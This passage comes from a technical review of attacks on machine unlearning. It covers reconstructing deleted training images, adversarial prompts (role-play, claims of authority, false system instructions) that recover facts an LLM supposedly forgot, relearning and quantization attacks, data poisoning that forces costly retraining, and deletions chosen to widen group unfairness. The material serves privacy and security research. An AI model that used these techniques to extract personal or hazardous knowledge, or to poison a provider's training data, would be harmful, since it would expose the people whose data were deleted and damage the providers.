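| Defence | Similarity of recovered images | Test accuracy |
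|---|---|---|
| None | 0.753 | 86.7% |
| Random noise | 0.474 | 10.0% |
| Pruning 90% of the update | 0.561 | 86.2% |
| UnlearnShield | 0.288 | 86.2% |

Although the noise reduced the model to random guessing, the attack still recovered images more similar to the originals than it did with UnlearnShield. The attack compares directions across millions of weights, so much of the random noise probably averages out. UnlearnShield instead calculates a small change to the unlearned weights so that the overall weight change points in a different direction. It also limits how far the weights move and keeps the model's output on the deleted image nearly the same.

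Xue and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and similarity rose only to 0.307. But this attacker still tried to match the altered weight change. An attacker who first tried to estimate and remove the alteration might do better.

Hu and colleagues tested weaker noise, which blurred the recovered images and reduced the model's accuracy by about 7%. Pruning 80% of the model's weights had a similar effect on the images and reduced accuracy by 17%. Fine-tuning on 100 additional images at a moderate learning rate gave at least as much protection and raised accuracy by 17%. The fine-tuning results do not support their conclusion that their defences seriously harm the model.

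For language models, Wu and colleagues found that strong noise during retraining removed most of the advantage of having both models, but left the retrained model barely better on the retained data than the pretrained model it started from. They then tried adding unrelated text, so that the difference between the models would reflect more than the deletion. Even ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text only slightly weakened the attack and more than doubled the cost of training.

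Another defence is to change the weights without changing the network's output. For example, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out often leaves the output the same. *WARP* uses such changes to hide the deleted record's gradient. This raised the squared error of reconstructed ImageNet images from 0.10 to 0.21. In separate tests with six unlearning methods, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.7% with NegGrad+ and changed by no more than 0.4 points with the others.

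Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRFU*, limit what the model keeps about each input in the first place. CRFU stands for compressive representation forgetting unlearning. One part of the model compresses an input X into a shorter representation Z, and another part predicts the label Y from Z. Training minimises

β I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y)

where I measures how much information two quantities share. A larger β makes the model discard more detail about the input, while the second term preserves what it needs to predict the label. To delete a record, the provider reduces the information that Z contains about it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

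Wang and colleagues deleted nine images and tried to reconstruct them from the changes in Z, which reveal at least as much as the model's final outputs. Higher reconstruction errors mean better protection.

| β | MNIST, reconstruction error | MNIST, accuracy | CIFAR-10, reconstruction error | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 231 | 97.45% | 1,174 | 84.75% |
| 0.01 | 313 | 96.99% | 1,189 | 84.00% |
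| 0.1 | 479 | 96.45% | 1,268 | 83.96% |
| 1 | 668 | 95.75% | 1,550 | 82.95% |

The strongest setting nearly tripled the error on MNIST but raised it by only 32% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by less than two points on both.

Larger deletions reduce accuracy much more. When Wang and colleagues deleted 6% of the training data, accuracy after CRFU was 94.7% on MNIST and 75.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6% and 86.7% after retraining. These tests used a β of 0.001 or less, which gives very little protection against reconstruction, so the accuracy loss from combining strong protection with large deletions is unknown. The provider also has to train the model this way from the start. The argument for CRFU's security covers only attackers who see the model's outputs, not someone with both sets of weights.

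*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) proposes two guarantees for unlearning: the model's answers should stay consistent with the remaining data, and the released models together should reveal little about any individual. Retraining provides only the first. Differential privacy can provide the second, and Bertran and colleagues recommend it as a defence against reconstruction, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that would not stop reconstruction of the deleted record, because it protects only the people whose data remain. For example, it allows a provider to publish exact sums before and after a deletion.

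## Privacy attack: recovering forgotten facts from a language model

Wu and colleagues' attack on deleted text required two versions of a model, but an attacker with only the new version can still ask it about the deleted facts in many different ways. This fails if the provider retrained from scratch, because the new model was never trained on those facts. An approximate method, however, may leave facts in the weights that some prompts can recover.

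In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft measured how often that happens. They also described the work in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a Microsoft Research blog post of 30 November 2026.

### What forget quality measures

The TOFU benchmark (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 200 authors and then made it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them.

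Four of the six unlearning methods in the comparison change the model's weights: NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, and RMU redirects the model's internal representations of the forget set. The other two, ICUL and SPUL, add to the prompt. ICUL adds examples, including a wrong answer to the question, and SPUL adds a learned set of numbers that steers the model away from the forgotten material.

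Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a model retrained only on data about the authors to be kept. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator divides the probability each model assigns to several wrong answers by the probability it assigns to a reworded correct answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' distributions of these ratios, and forget quality is the test's p-value.

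| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 10 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Attack success, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Not tested |
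| No unlearning | Not given | Not given | Not given | 87.5% |

A score of 0.999 does not mean that the model has forgotten 99.9% of the facts. It means that the test could not tell the two models apart, and with only 40 questions about two authors, the test can miss a lot. For n questions, a low score is roughly

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

where D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The same gap therefore gives a much lower score when the forget set is larger. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two prompt-based methods break down as the forget set grows, and they left them out of the attack for that reason. But SPUL's three scores correspond to gaps of about 0.22, 0.17 and 0.14, which show no sign of a breakdown. The test may simply have had enough questions to detect a difference that was there all along.

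### An attack that keeps asking

A second language model wrote attack prompts for the 40 questions about the two forgotten authors. It used eight approaches, including role-play, claims of authority and rewording, and revised prompts that failed. A third model, trained on TOFU, compared each reply with the correct answer and scored the leakage from 0 to 1. A score above 0.2 counted as a success.

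The attack succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for what the paper calls the "unprotected base model". This presumably means the model that had trained on TOFU and unlearned nothing. But the paper also uses "base" for the original Llama, and if that model scored 87.5% without training on TOFU's fictional authors, the results would be very weak evidence that the attack recovered forgotten facts.

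A model can have both a high forget quality and a high attack success rate because forget quality depends on the probabilities of fixed answers to fixed questions, while attack success depends on the text the model generates. One successful prompt is enough to recover a fact, so even a small chance of success per prompt adds up over repeated attempts.

Clever wording explains at most part of the difference. Prompts that asked the question almost directly succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, not far below the 82.5% to 90.0% for claims of authority and false system instructions. Multiple-choice prompts had the lowest success rates, from 45.0% to 70.0%.

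### How many of the leaks were real

Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, ten independent guesses will include at least one correct answer 65% of the time. The obvious control is to attack a model that never saw the facts. Gupta and colleagues needed such a model to calculate forget quality, but they don't report attacking it.

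In the main example of a recovered fact, the model correctly said after unlearning with SimNPO that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. Other examples are much harder to explain by luck. After unlearning with NPO, the model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's knowledge of sociology.

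The automated judge made mistakes too. One of the researchers checked ten of the 1,280 replies without seeing their scores, and agreed with the judge about seven. In one of the three disagreements, the judge gave a leakage score of 0.739 to a reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, although the benchmark lists them as a florist and a game developer. In another, the judge scored a correct disclosure at 0.190, just too low to count as a leak. The researchers chose the ten replies to cover a range of cases, so 70% is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

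The check is least reassuring for RMU, which had the highest attack success rate. Two of its three replies wrongly said an author wrote about computer programming, and one of those was counted as a leak. The third mostly expanded on information already in the question.

Gupta and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. This is weak support, because a false answer can share most of its wording with the true one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports stronger evidence for its automated judge, which agreed closely with human experts after careful prompt design and calibration.

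Some evidence suggests that guessing isn't the main explanation. If most leaks came from easy questions, the same questions should leak whichever method the provider used. But the correlations between methods were low, from −0.02 to 0.29. A noisy judge could also produce low correlations, so this evidence doesn't replace the missing control.

In the experiment, the judge had the correct answer and could signal when the attacking model should try again. A real attacker would also have to work without this check, and one who received three different accounts of what a person's parents did for a living would not know which to believe.

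The study therefore shows that unlearned facts can come back, but the success rates may well overstate how many do.

### The same questions in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, and asked them without adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95%, counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

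This is less encouraging for providers than it looks. A reply counted as a leak only if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, so if the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would hardly ever count. Gupta and colleagues don't report how well the model answered these questions before unlearning, and it may never have been able to recall English training data in Hindi. They caution against comparing these rates directly with those from the English attacks. Nobody yet knows how the English attacks would perform in translation.

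All four methods had the same leak rate in six of the seven languages, as one would expect if the few leaks came from easily guessed answers, such as the birthplace.

### Looking for hidden knowledge inside the model

Another way to find out whether a model has lost a fact is to examine its internal calculations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

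When the models had to answer 1,987 multiple-choice questions by picking a letter, they appeared to have forgotten the answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had got right. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) had warned that multiple-choice tests may obscure what a model writes when it answers freely. The low success of multiple-choice prompts against TOFU models may have a similar cause.

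Shone and Dunlap found two main ways unlearning hides an answer. The methods with the best scores on the standard test behave like a backdoor. When the input concerns cybersecurity, certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active than before, which adds noise and disrupts the calculation. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end.

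Small changes to a model can bring back forgotten answers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. One of the models had about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put some correct answers back in first place. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cancelling a single direction in the model's internal activity raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

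Restoring neurons is a good diagnostic test but a poor attack, because it requires the original weights, and anyone who has those can use the original model. A high probability for the right answer does not show that the model would write that answer when asked. The study did not cover personal data or test whether the models could help somebody carry out a cyberattack.

Probes have a similar limitation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to see what information it contains. *Suppression is not Deletion* used probes on code models that had unlearned outdated ways of calling software libraries, and the probes could still distinguish outdated from current usage. That information could be present without any user being able to extract it.

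### Further training and lower precision

Someone who downloads a model's weights can also run a relearning attack, which involves training the unlearned model a little more to see whether the missing knowledge returns. If the extra training data contain the missing facts, the model may have learned them again rather than retained them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises many tests for this reason.

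Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem. The attacker receives some of the facts the model was supposed to forget, trains the model on them, and asks about other facts of the same kind that nobody could work out from the first set. Any improvement on the second set must come from knowledge still in the weights. 凤凰网 reports that accuracy on the second set recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

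Deeb and Roger also warn that tests may overstate how robust unlearning is if the model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning, as with TOFU. A real person's details may have entered a model during its main training, perhaps from many web pages, and could be harder to remove than details about TOFU's invented authors.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* found that a model may still be able to infer an erased fact from related facts, even when its confidence in those facts is low. For example, a model that has forgotten where someone works but retains their job title and colleagues might still be able to infer the employer.

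Quantization, which lowers a model's numerical precision, can bring back forgotten knowledge without training. It is a routine way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. With four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so quantization erases the change. A move to 0.46 would survive because it rounds to 0.5.

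Providers therefore face a trade-off, because small changes protect the model's other knowledge but rounding can cancel them. Xu and colleagues describe a similar tension for unlearning in general, in which too much change makes the model collapse and too little leaves the forgotten information recoverable.

They tested their method, FIT, against both kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. For relearning, they assumed that the attacker had none of the deleted data and trained the model on retained text, unrelated text or a mixture. After training on the mixture and after four-bit compression, FIT stayed closer than the other methods to a model that had never seen the deleted text. It was competitive in the other two tests but not the closest. The score falls when a model recovers the deleted text, but also when it predicts that text much worse than a model that never saw it. Plain gradient ascent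 scored close to zero throughout for the second reason, because it had already badly damaged the model.

### Building models that cannot recall

Some newer methods try to make recovery harder by being more selective about what they change. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), the aim is to leave general knowledge alone and remove only what is specific to a fact. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's input a, and the gradient δ at its output. Sondej and Yang find the directions that are common across many texts and remove them from both vectors, so that the update uses

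(δ − Qδ)(a − Pa)ᵀ

where Pa and Qδ are the parts of a and δ that lie in the common directions. An ordinary update might make a model worse at biology in general, which it could quickly relearn from any biology textbook. An update that targets only the specific fact should be harder to reverse with other text.

A developer can also keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tests language models trained on data with dangerous biology filtered out. To simulate an attack, the researchers trained these models on 300 million tokens of expert-selected biology papers. The filtered models improved, but still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered ones on a test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers hope filtering will stop attackers who have little good data, but don't expect it to withstand unlimited training on such data.

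Anthropic and the company AE Studio developed a method called GRAM, which adds separate groups of neurons to every layer during training. Each group learns from one category of sensitive material, such as virology, and the developer can later remove that group. AE Studio (2026) reports that the removal withstood simulated attackers' attempts to train the knowledge back in. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

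Neither approach suits individual deletion requests well. A developer can decide before training to leave out virology, but cannot know which people will later ask for deletion. Like SISA, GRAM isolates data in advance, but its compartments hold whole subjects. If one compartment held all personal data, the developer would have to either keep everyone's data or delete all of it.

### Whether hiding a fact is enough

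These results may weaken the case for approximate unlearning as a compromise between CNIL, which sometimes accepts output filters, and the legal scholars who call for full retraining. Approximate unlearning changes the model itself, but if it only suppresses the information, it may give the person little more protection than a filter would.

The practical case for suppression is that people are harmed when information about them reaches someone else, and a filter can prevent much of that immediately. The provider can also update the filter when someone finds a way around it. Unlearning can lead a model to replace true information with false information. The TOFU models sometimes confidently made up facts in place of those they had forgotten, and a real person might object just as much to false claims about their parents or career.

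Suppression works much less well for open models. Downloaded weights do not include the provider's filter, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune or compress the model. The prompts in Gupta and colleagues' study needed no access to the weights, so they could also be tried on a closed service.

California's Assembly Bill 1008 covers personal information in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. A model that reveals a fact only after several attempts is arguably still capable of outputting it, although a court might treat a lucky guess differently.

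A regulator that required removal would also need a way to check it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting, and no standard benchmark tests models against an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the unlearning method. Until such tests exist, a provider can show only that particular attacks failed, which doesn't prove that the information is gone.

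## Cost attack: forcing the provider to retrain

Some unlearning methods switch between a fast update and full retraining, so an attacker who can force retraining can raise the provider's computing costs. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) presents such an attack, which works without extracting any data or causing errors. The attacker contributes slightly altered training examples and later asks the provider to delete them. Each deletion uses up an unusually large part of the error that the unlearning method tolerates, so the provider has to retrain much more often.

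### How certified removal decides when to retrain

The attack targets certified removal, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for linear models such as logistic regression. It comes with a guarantee that for any set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that an observer can hardly tell whether the provider unlearned or retrained.

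The fast update is Koh and Liang's influence-function step. It changes the weights by Δθ and usually misses the new minimum slightly. The length of the total loss's gradient at the updated weights measures this error, since the gradient would be zero at the minimum.

To hide the error, the provider adds a term bᵀθ to the total loss before training. The entries of b are secret random numbers with standard deviation σ, and the term adds b to the gradient. If the leftover gradient after an update is u, the weights are exactly the minimum the provider would have reached by drawing b − u instead of b. An observer who doesn't know b can't reliably tell the two cases apart if u is small compared with σ.

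The provider keeps a running upper bound, β, on the length of u. It starts at zero, and each deletion adds

γ ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖

Here X is the table of features for the remaining examples, and ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector of length one. XΔθ lists how much the model's score changes for each of those examples, and γ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. The provider retrains from scratch with fresh noise, and resets β to zero, once β passes the trigger value

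σε / √(2 log(3/(2δ)))

In Guo and colleagues' tests, retraining took about a thousand times as long as a fast update, and the provider could make up to 10,000 fast updates before it had to retrain. But the guarantee covers only privacy and doesn't limit how often the provider retrains.

### How altered data use up the allowance

The weight change Δθ appears twice in the formula for β, so a deletion that moves the weights four times as far adds sixteen times as much to β. Most of Marchant and colleagues' experiments used σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, which give a trigger value of 2.28. The other numbers in this example are invented, including γ = 0.25 and ‖X‖ = 100. A fast update counts as 1 unit of computation and a retraining as 1,000.

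| | Ordinary record | Poisoned record |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change, ‖Δθ‖ | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Change in scores, ‖XΔθ‖ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Amount added to β | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Deletions before one forces a retraining | 91 | 5 |
| Average cost per request | 12 | 168 |

To find such records, the attacker starts with genuine examples and alters their features, leaving the labels alone. With P for the altered examples, the problem is to

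maximise ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖, where Δθ is the weight change from deleting P,

subject to two conditions. The weights θ must be those that the provider gets by training on the clean data and P together, and every altered example must stay within a set distance of the original. This is another two-level problem. The attacker doesn't know the noise b, but its average is zero, so they leave it out.

The attacker solves the problem by projected gradient descent. In each round, they move the features in the direction that increases β most. If this takes an example outside the allowed range, they move it to the nearest allowed point. Ten rounds were enough. The calculation assumes that the provider deletes all of P at once, but the attack also worked when the attacker requested the deletions one at a time.

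Evaluating the full formula is slow because X covers all the remaining training data. Marchant and colleagues therefore tried two goals that are faster to compute: the size of the weight change, ‖Δθ‖, and the size of the gradient, ‖∇L(P; θ)‖, which doesn't require the Hessian. The attacker can also pretend that the model was trained on the clean data alone, which removes the second level of the problem. The table shows results for 20 altered images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8. With unaltered images, the provider made about 130 fast updates before its first retraining.

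| What the attacker maximises | Fast updates before retraining | Attack time | Fast updates, simplified model | Attack time, simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 7.0 | 39.2 s | 7.1 | 24.4 s |
| Weight change | 8.0 | 29.0 s | 8.2 | 8.7 s |
| Gradient | 16.3 | 23.1 s | 19.2 | 3.5 s |

The simplified weight-change attack is nearly as effective as the full one and takes less than a quarter of the time, so Marchant and colleagues used it for most of their other tests.

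### How much more often the provider retrained

The provider in these experiments trained logistic regression models on four datasets: MNIST, only the 3s and 8s from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and smartphone sensor readings labelled with six activities. In the main tests, the altered examples made up less than 1% of the training data. In a longer test, the attacker contributed 500 altered examples and had them all deleted one by one.

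| Dataset | Fast updates before first retraining, ordinary data | Same, altered data | Requests that forced retraining in the long test, ordinary data | Same, altered data | Estimated rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.27% | 4.43% | 3.3 times |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.2 | 0.66% | 7.69% | 10 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.18% | 2.6 times |
| Sensor readings | 42.2 | 9.0 | 2.37% | 9.37% | 3.8 times |

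The last column is a rough calculation from the long test, again assuming that one retraining takes as much computation as 1,000 fast updates. By this estimate, the provider under attack still used less than a tenth of the computation it would have needed to retrain after every request, so at these settings the attack reduces the saving but does not eliminate it.

The attack forces retraining much more often when less noise is used. With σ at 1 instead of 10, the first deletion of an altered image of a 3 or 8 usually forced retraining. Over 500 such deletions, 53.6% forced retraining, compared with 5.65% for ordinary data, so the provider lost about half of what fast updates would save. The first test used only five altered images. With 500 in the training data, the model may have adapted to them, which would reduce the effect of each deletion.

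The attack did not weaken during the long test. Retraining became somewhat more frequent as the altered examples were removed, probably because the attacker had designed them for a model trained only on clean data, and each removal brought the provider's model closer to that. But the attack stops when the altered examples run out. For the 3s and 8s, the attacker needed about 4% of the training data to cause about 38 retrainings instead of 3. To continue, they would have to contribute new examples and wait for the provider to train on them.

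Knowing the provider's data hardly helped the attacker. The white-box attacker could see the other users' data and the model, apart from the noise. The grey-box attacker knew only the type of model and prepared the attack on similar data. On MNIST, the provider made 18.5 fast updates before retraining in the white-box test and 19.0 in the grey-box test. But the grey-box attacker's data came from the official MNIST test set, which resembles the training data more closely than data a real attacker is likely to find.

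The alterations may be easier to notice than a reader would expect from the 5% limit. The standard limit allowed the attacker to change pixels by an average of 5% of the full brightness range. The attacker could spread this change over the image or concentrate it in a few places, which is enough to turn 39 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white. On the 3s and 8s, the provider made 8.2 fast updates before retraining under this limit, compared with 82 when no single pixel could change by more than 5%. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from large changes to a few pixels. Marchant and colleagues did not test whether a human reviewer would spot them.

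### Why the privacy guarantee survives

The attack makes β grow faster, but β is still a valid upper bound on the error. The provider retrains before the error becomes too large for the noise to mask, so the deleted data are as well protected as before. Accuracy also hardly changes. In the main test on the 3s and 8s, the initial model scored 95.4% with or without the altered examples. The attack therefore differs from poisoning that causes misclassification and from large numbers of requests that gradually degrade a language model.

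Marchant and colleagues compare the cost attack to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overloads a website until ordinary users can't reach it. A typical denial-of-service attack needs a huge number of requests, but a handful may be enough here because each one triggers a disproportionate amount of work. The old model can keep answering queries while the provider retrains, but other people's deletions may have to wait.

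The experiments provide little evidence of financial damage, since retraining logistic regression on small images is inexpensive. Retraining a larger model would cost a provider more, but Guo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover deep neural networks.

### Limiting the bill

Adding more noise raises the trigger value, and a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) makes the model less sensitive to any one record. The table shows how both settings affected the model for 3s and 8s, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

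| Noise, σ | Penalty, λ | Accuracy | Fast updates before retraining, ordinary data | Same, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 512 |

Increasing the noise tenfold lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points at the weaker penalty and did not lower it at the stronger one. The stronger penalty itself lowered accuracy by about 3 points but allowed far more fast updates, even under attack. With a very weak penalty of 0.00001, however, raising the noise σ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 91.9%, and the provider then had to retrain after every honest request.

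The provider could instead accept a larger ε. Doubling ε doubles the trigger value, just as doubling σ does, but it weakens the privacy guarantee for everyone. An attacker can also cancel out the doubling by making each weight change about 1.4 times as large.

Filtering the training data is less promising. Small alterations are hard to detect, and a rule that rejects records with a large influence on the model would also reject some genuine ones. People with unusual records would be the most likely to have their data excluded.

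Limiting the number of requests per account is a weak defence because the attacker may need only a few requests and can open more accounts. The provider could do better by using the addition to β that it calculates for every deletion. After an unexpected retraining, it could check its records to see which contributors had used up most of the allowance. It could then remove all their remaining data at once, so that they could not force another retraining with the same batch of poison. Using several accounts would make the attacker harder to stop this way, but they would lose each account after using it.

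Batching deletions is the provider's most reliable way to limit retraining. If it processes deletions once a month, it retrains at most twelve times a year, whatever anyone submits. Batching doesn't slow the growth of β and can speed it up. In the invented example, five poisoned records deleted separately add 2.0 to β. If all five move the weights in the same direction, deleting them together adds 5² × 0.4 = 10. The provider then has to retrain, but only once for the whole batch.

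The drawback is that personal data stay in the model for longer. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", but CNIL accepts periodic retraining, which suggests that some delay is allowed.

### Requests that reach every shard

SISA has no error allowance to use up, and a request to delete one record never costs more than retraining one shard. An attacker can still raise costs by choosing which records to delete, without altering any of them. If the provider handles K requests together and they fall at random among S shards, the expected share of the data it has to retrain on is roughly

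1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

according to the analysis by Bourtoule and colleagues. With 20 shards, this comes to 64% for 20 requests and 95% for 60, which is why the saving from sharding disappears at about three requests per shard. An attacker who knows where each record is stored can reach all 20 shards with 20 requests.

If the attacker also chooses records from the first slice of each shard, the provider has no useful saved weights to return to and loses the benefit of slicing. Slicing speeds up retraining for a random request by at most 1.5 times on average, so the attacker gains less from this than from targeting more shards.

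Providers normally keep secret how they divide the data into shards. But an attacker who could inspect the models trained on each shard could guess a record's shard the way Gupta and colleagues did. A provider could put all of one person's records in a single shard, which would at least force the attacker to use many accounts.

More shards make each deletion faster but do not always reduce the worst-case retraining time. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports retraining times for 5, 50 and 200 shards. On the Adult census data, the time for one shard fell from 6.1 milliseconds with 5 shards to 1.2 with 200. Retraining every shard in turn would take about 30 milliseconds with 5 shards and 240 with 200, presumably because each training run has some fixed overhead. On Covertype, a dataset about forests, the total would fall from 17 seconds to 5. Accuracy dropped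 by 1.4 points on both datasets. More shards also mean more models to train and store, and *SoK* (2026), an overview of unlearning, concludes that later improvements have not removed this trade-off.

Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the people most likely to request deletion into a few small shards. In a test with three imaginary countries whose residents request deletion at different rates, this reduced the expected amount of retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. The scheme relies on knowing who will request deletion. It puts records that seem unlikely to be deleted into the largest shards, so an attacker could pose as a low-risk user and then request the deletions that require the most retraining.

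In *IDSISA*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) group records by their similarity and their influence on the model. When they deleted 500 images scattered across CIFAR-10, plain SISA had to retrain all ten shards and IDSISA had to retrain eight. The grouping works better when the deleted records resemble one another, but an attacker can easily choose records that don't.

IDSISA also lets the unaffected models help retrain the affected ones, which improves accuracy but breaks SISA's isolation. If model A has helped train model B, a later deletion from A's shard means retraining A, B and any model that B has helped train since.

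S K and colleagues tested this with eight consecutive requests, each to delete images from one class. The deleted images were in 4 to 8 of the ten shards each time. The links between models meant the provider had to retrain additional shards in five of the eight cases, and twice it had to retrain all ten. In total, the links raised the number of shard retrainings from 48 to 61. S K and colleagues call the sequence adversarial, but they didn't optimise it to cause as much retraining as possible, so a deliberate attacker might force even more.

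The provider can clear the links by periodically retraining every shard. Doing this after every five requests would add about 12 minutes per request, more than twice the 5.5 minutes that IDSISA saves compared with SISA.

### Methods with a fixed running time

An attacker cannot force extra retraining if every deletion takes the same amount of work. Linear regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models all have exact deletion formulas with this property. Linear regression is safe because the curvature of a squared error never changes, which makes γ zero in the formula for β, so the fast update leaves no error to accumulate.

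Some approximate methods for neural networks run for a set number of steps and never fall back on retraining. Marchant and colleagues consider these methods immune to the slow-down attack but warn that poisoned data could still leave traces of the deleted records or make the resulting model unpredictable.

A provider can also do the unlearning work in advance. *Prompt Certified Machine Unlearning with Randomized Gradient Smoothing and Quantization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) combines training and unlearning in a single operation that prepares the model for a series of deletions. A request covered by that preparation should not force retraining, but an attacker could try to use up the covered deletions.

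Methods that only occasionally need a rebuild are still vulnerable. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* describes one that bases part of its model on around 0.5% of the data. A larger share can improve accuracy, but it makes rebuilds more likely and increases the computation each one needs. If deleting a record from that share triggers a rebuild, an attacker who could identify those records could force rebuilds regularly. Marchant and colleagues also consider a fast deletion method for k-means clustering vulnerable, but harder to attack because the computation it needs does not change smoothly with the data, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

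They wanted slow-down attacks tested on deep networks once certified unlearning methods existed for such networks. S K and colleagues describe one such method, published by Koloskova and colleagues in 2025, which adds noise while fine-tuning the model on the retain set. Poisoned data cannot slow a deletion if the number of fine-tuning steps is fixed in advance, but if the provider continues until the model passes some test, an attacker could look for data that make it take longer to pass.

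## Fairness attack: deletions that widen the gap between groups

A fairness attack changes who receives a model's wrong predictions, whereas a cost attack leaves the predictions almost unchanged. In *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who picks genuine student records for deletion. After the update, the model treats male and female students less equally, while its overall accuracy is meant to stay about the same.

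### Measuring unequal treatment

The attack's target is equalized odds. A model satisfies this condition if, among people with the same true outcome, its predictions do not depend on their group. With Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the prediction, and a and b for the two groups,

P(Ŷ = 1 | group a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group b, Y = y)

for both y = 1 and y = 0. If 1 means passing a course, the model has to recognise future passes equally often in both groups, and mistake future fails for passes equally often. Real models rarely manage this exactly. The absolute equalized odds difference (AEOD) measures how far they miss, by averaging the gap among students who pass and the gap among students who fail. It runs from 0, for equal treatment, to 1.

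In this invented example, each group has 50 students who pass and 50 who fail:

| Students the model expects to pass | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion, among those who pass | 45 (90%) | 43 (86%) | 0.04 |
| Before the deletion, among those who fail | 10 (20%) | 8 (16%) | 0.04 |
| After the deletion, among those who pass | 47 (94%) | 39 (78%) | 0.16 |
| After the deletion, among those who fail | 12 (24%) | 4 (8%) | 0.16 |

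The AEOD rises from 0.04 to 0.16, yet the model is still right about 85% of students, both overall and within each group. In group B, it now misses four more of the students who pass but correctly identifies four more of those who fail. A college that offered advanced places to the students the model predicted would pass would turn away 11 of group B's 50 successful students and 3 of group A's.

### How the attacker chooses records

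The attacker poses as someone who contributed data. They cannot alter the training data beforehand, as a poisoner would, and can only submit deletion requests. With R for the retain set and θ′ for the weights after unlearning, they

maximise L_fair(R; θ′) − λ L(R; θ′)

The first term measures unfairness. The second is the ordinary training loss, which the attacker keeps low so that a drop in accuracy does not reveal the attack. λ sets the balance between them and was 1 in the experiments.

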